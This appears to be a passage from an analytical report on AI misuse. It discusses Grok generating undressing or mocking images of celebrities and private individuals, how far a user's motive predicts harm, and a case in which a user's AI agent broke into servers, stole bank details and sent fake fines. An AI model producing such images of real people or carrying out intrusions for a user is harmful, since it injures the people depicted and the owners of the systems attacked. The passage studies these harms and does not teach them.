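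Repeat users were not necessarily more malicious than the others. Someone may make 34 pictures of film stars out of a private obsession, while someone who wants to drive a classmate out of school may make only one picture of her. The most frequent named targets included Donald Trump as well as singers and actresses. A user who put Trump in a bunny costume probably wanted to mock him, which is a different motive from wanting to see an actress undressed, but each request counts as one case.

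About 23% of the people in the pictures were private individuals rather than celebrities, politicians or other public figures. That figure is uncertain because the software that sorted people into these groups was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. A single picture that reaches a private person's employer or school may do more harm than a hundred pictures of a celebrity whose fans know they are fake.

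Grok's users could do harm with a single request because the picture itself was harmful. Most dangerous help leads to harm only if the person takes further steps. Somebody who gets instructions for a weapon still has to find materials, build it and decide to use it, and a person who was only curious will almost certainly do none of these things. Motive should therefore predict harm much better for weapons than for public images.

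Motive only partly predicts harm when an agent does the work. BabidiGhost's agent carried out the break-ins itself, but he still chose to steal bank details and send fake fines. A curious person with the same agent might have stopped at the first server and warned its owner, or might have let it run overnight to see how many servers it could break into.
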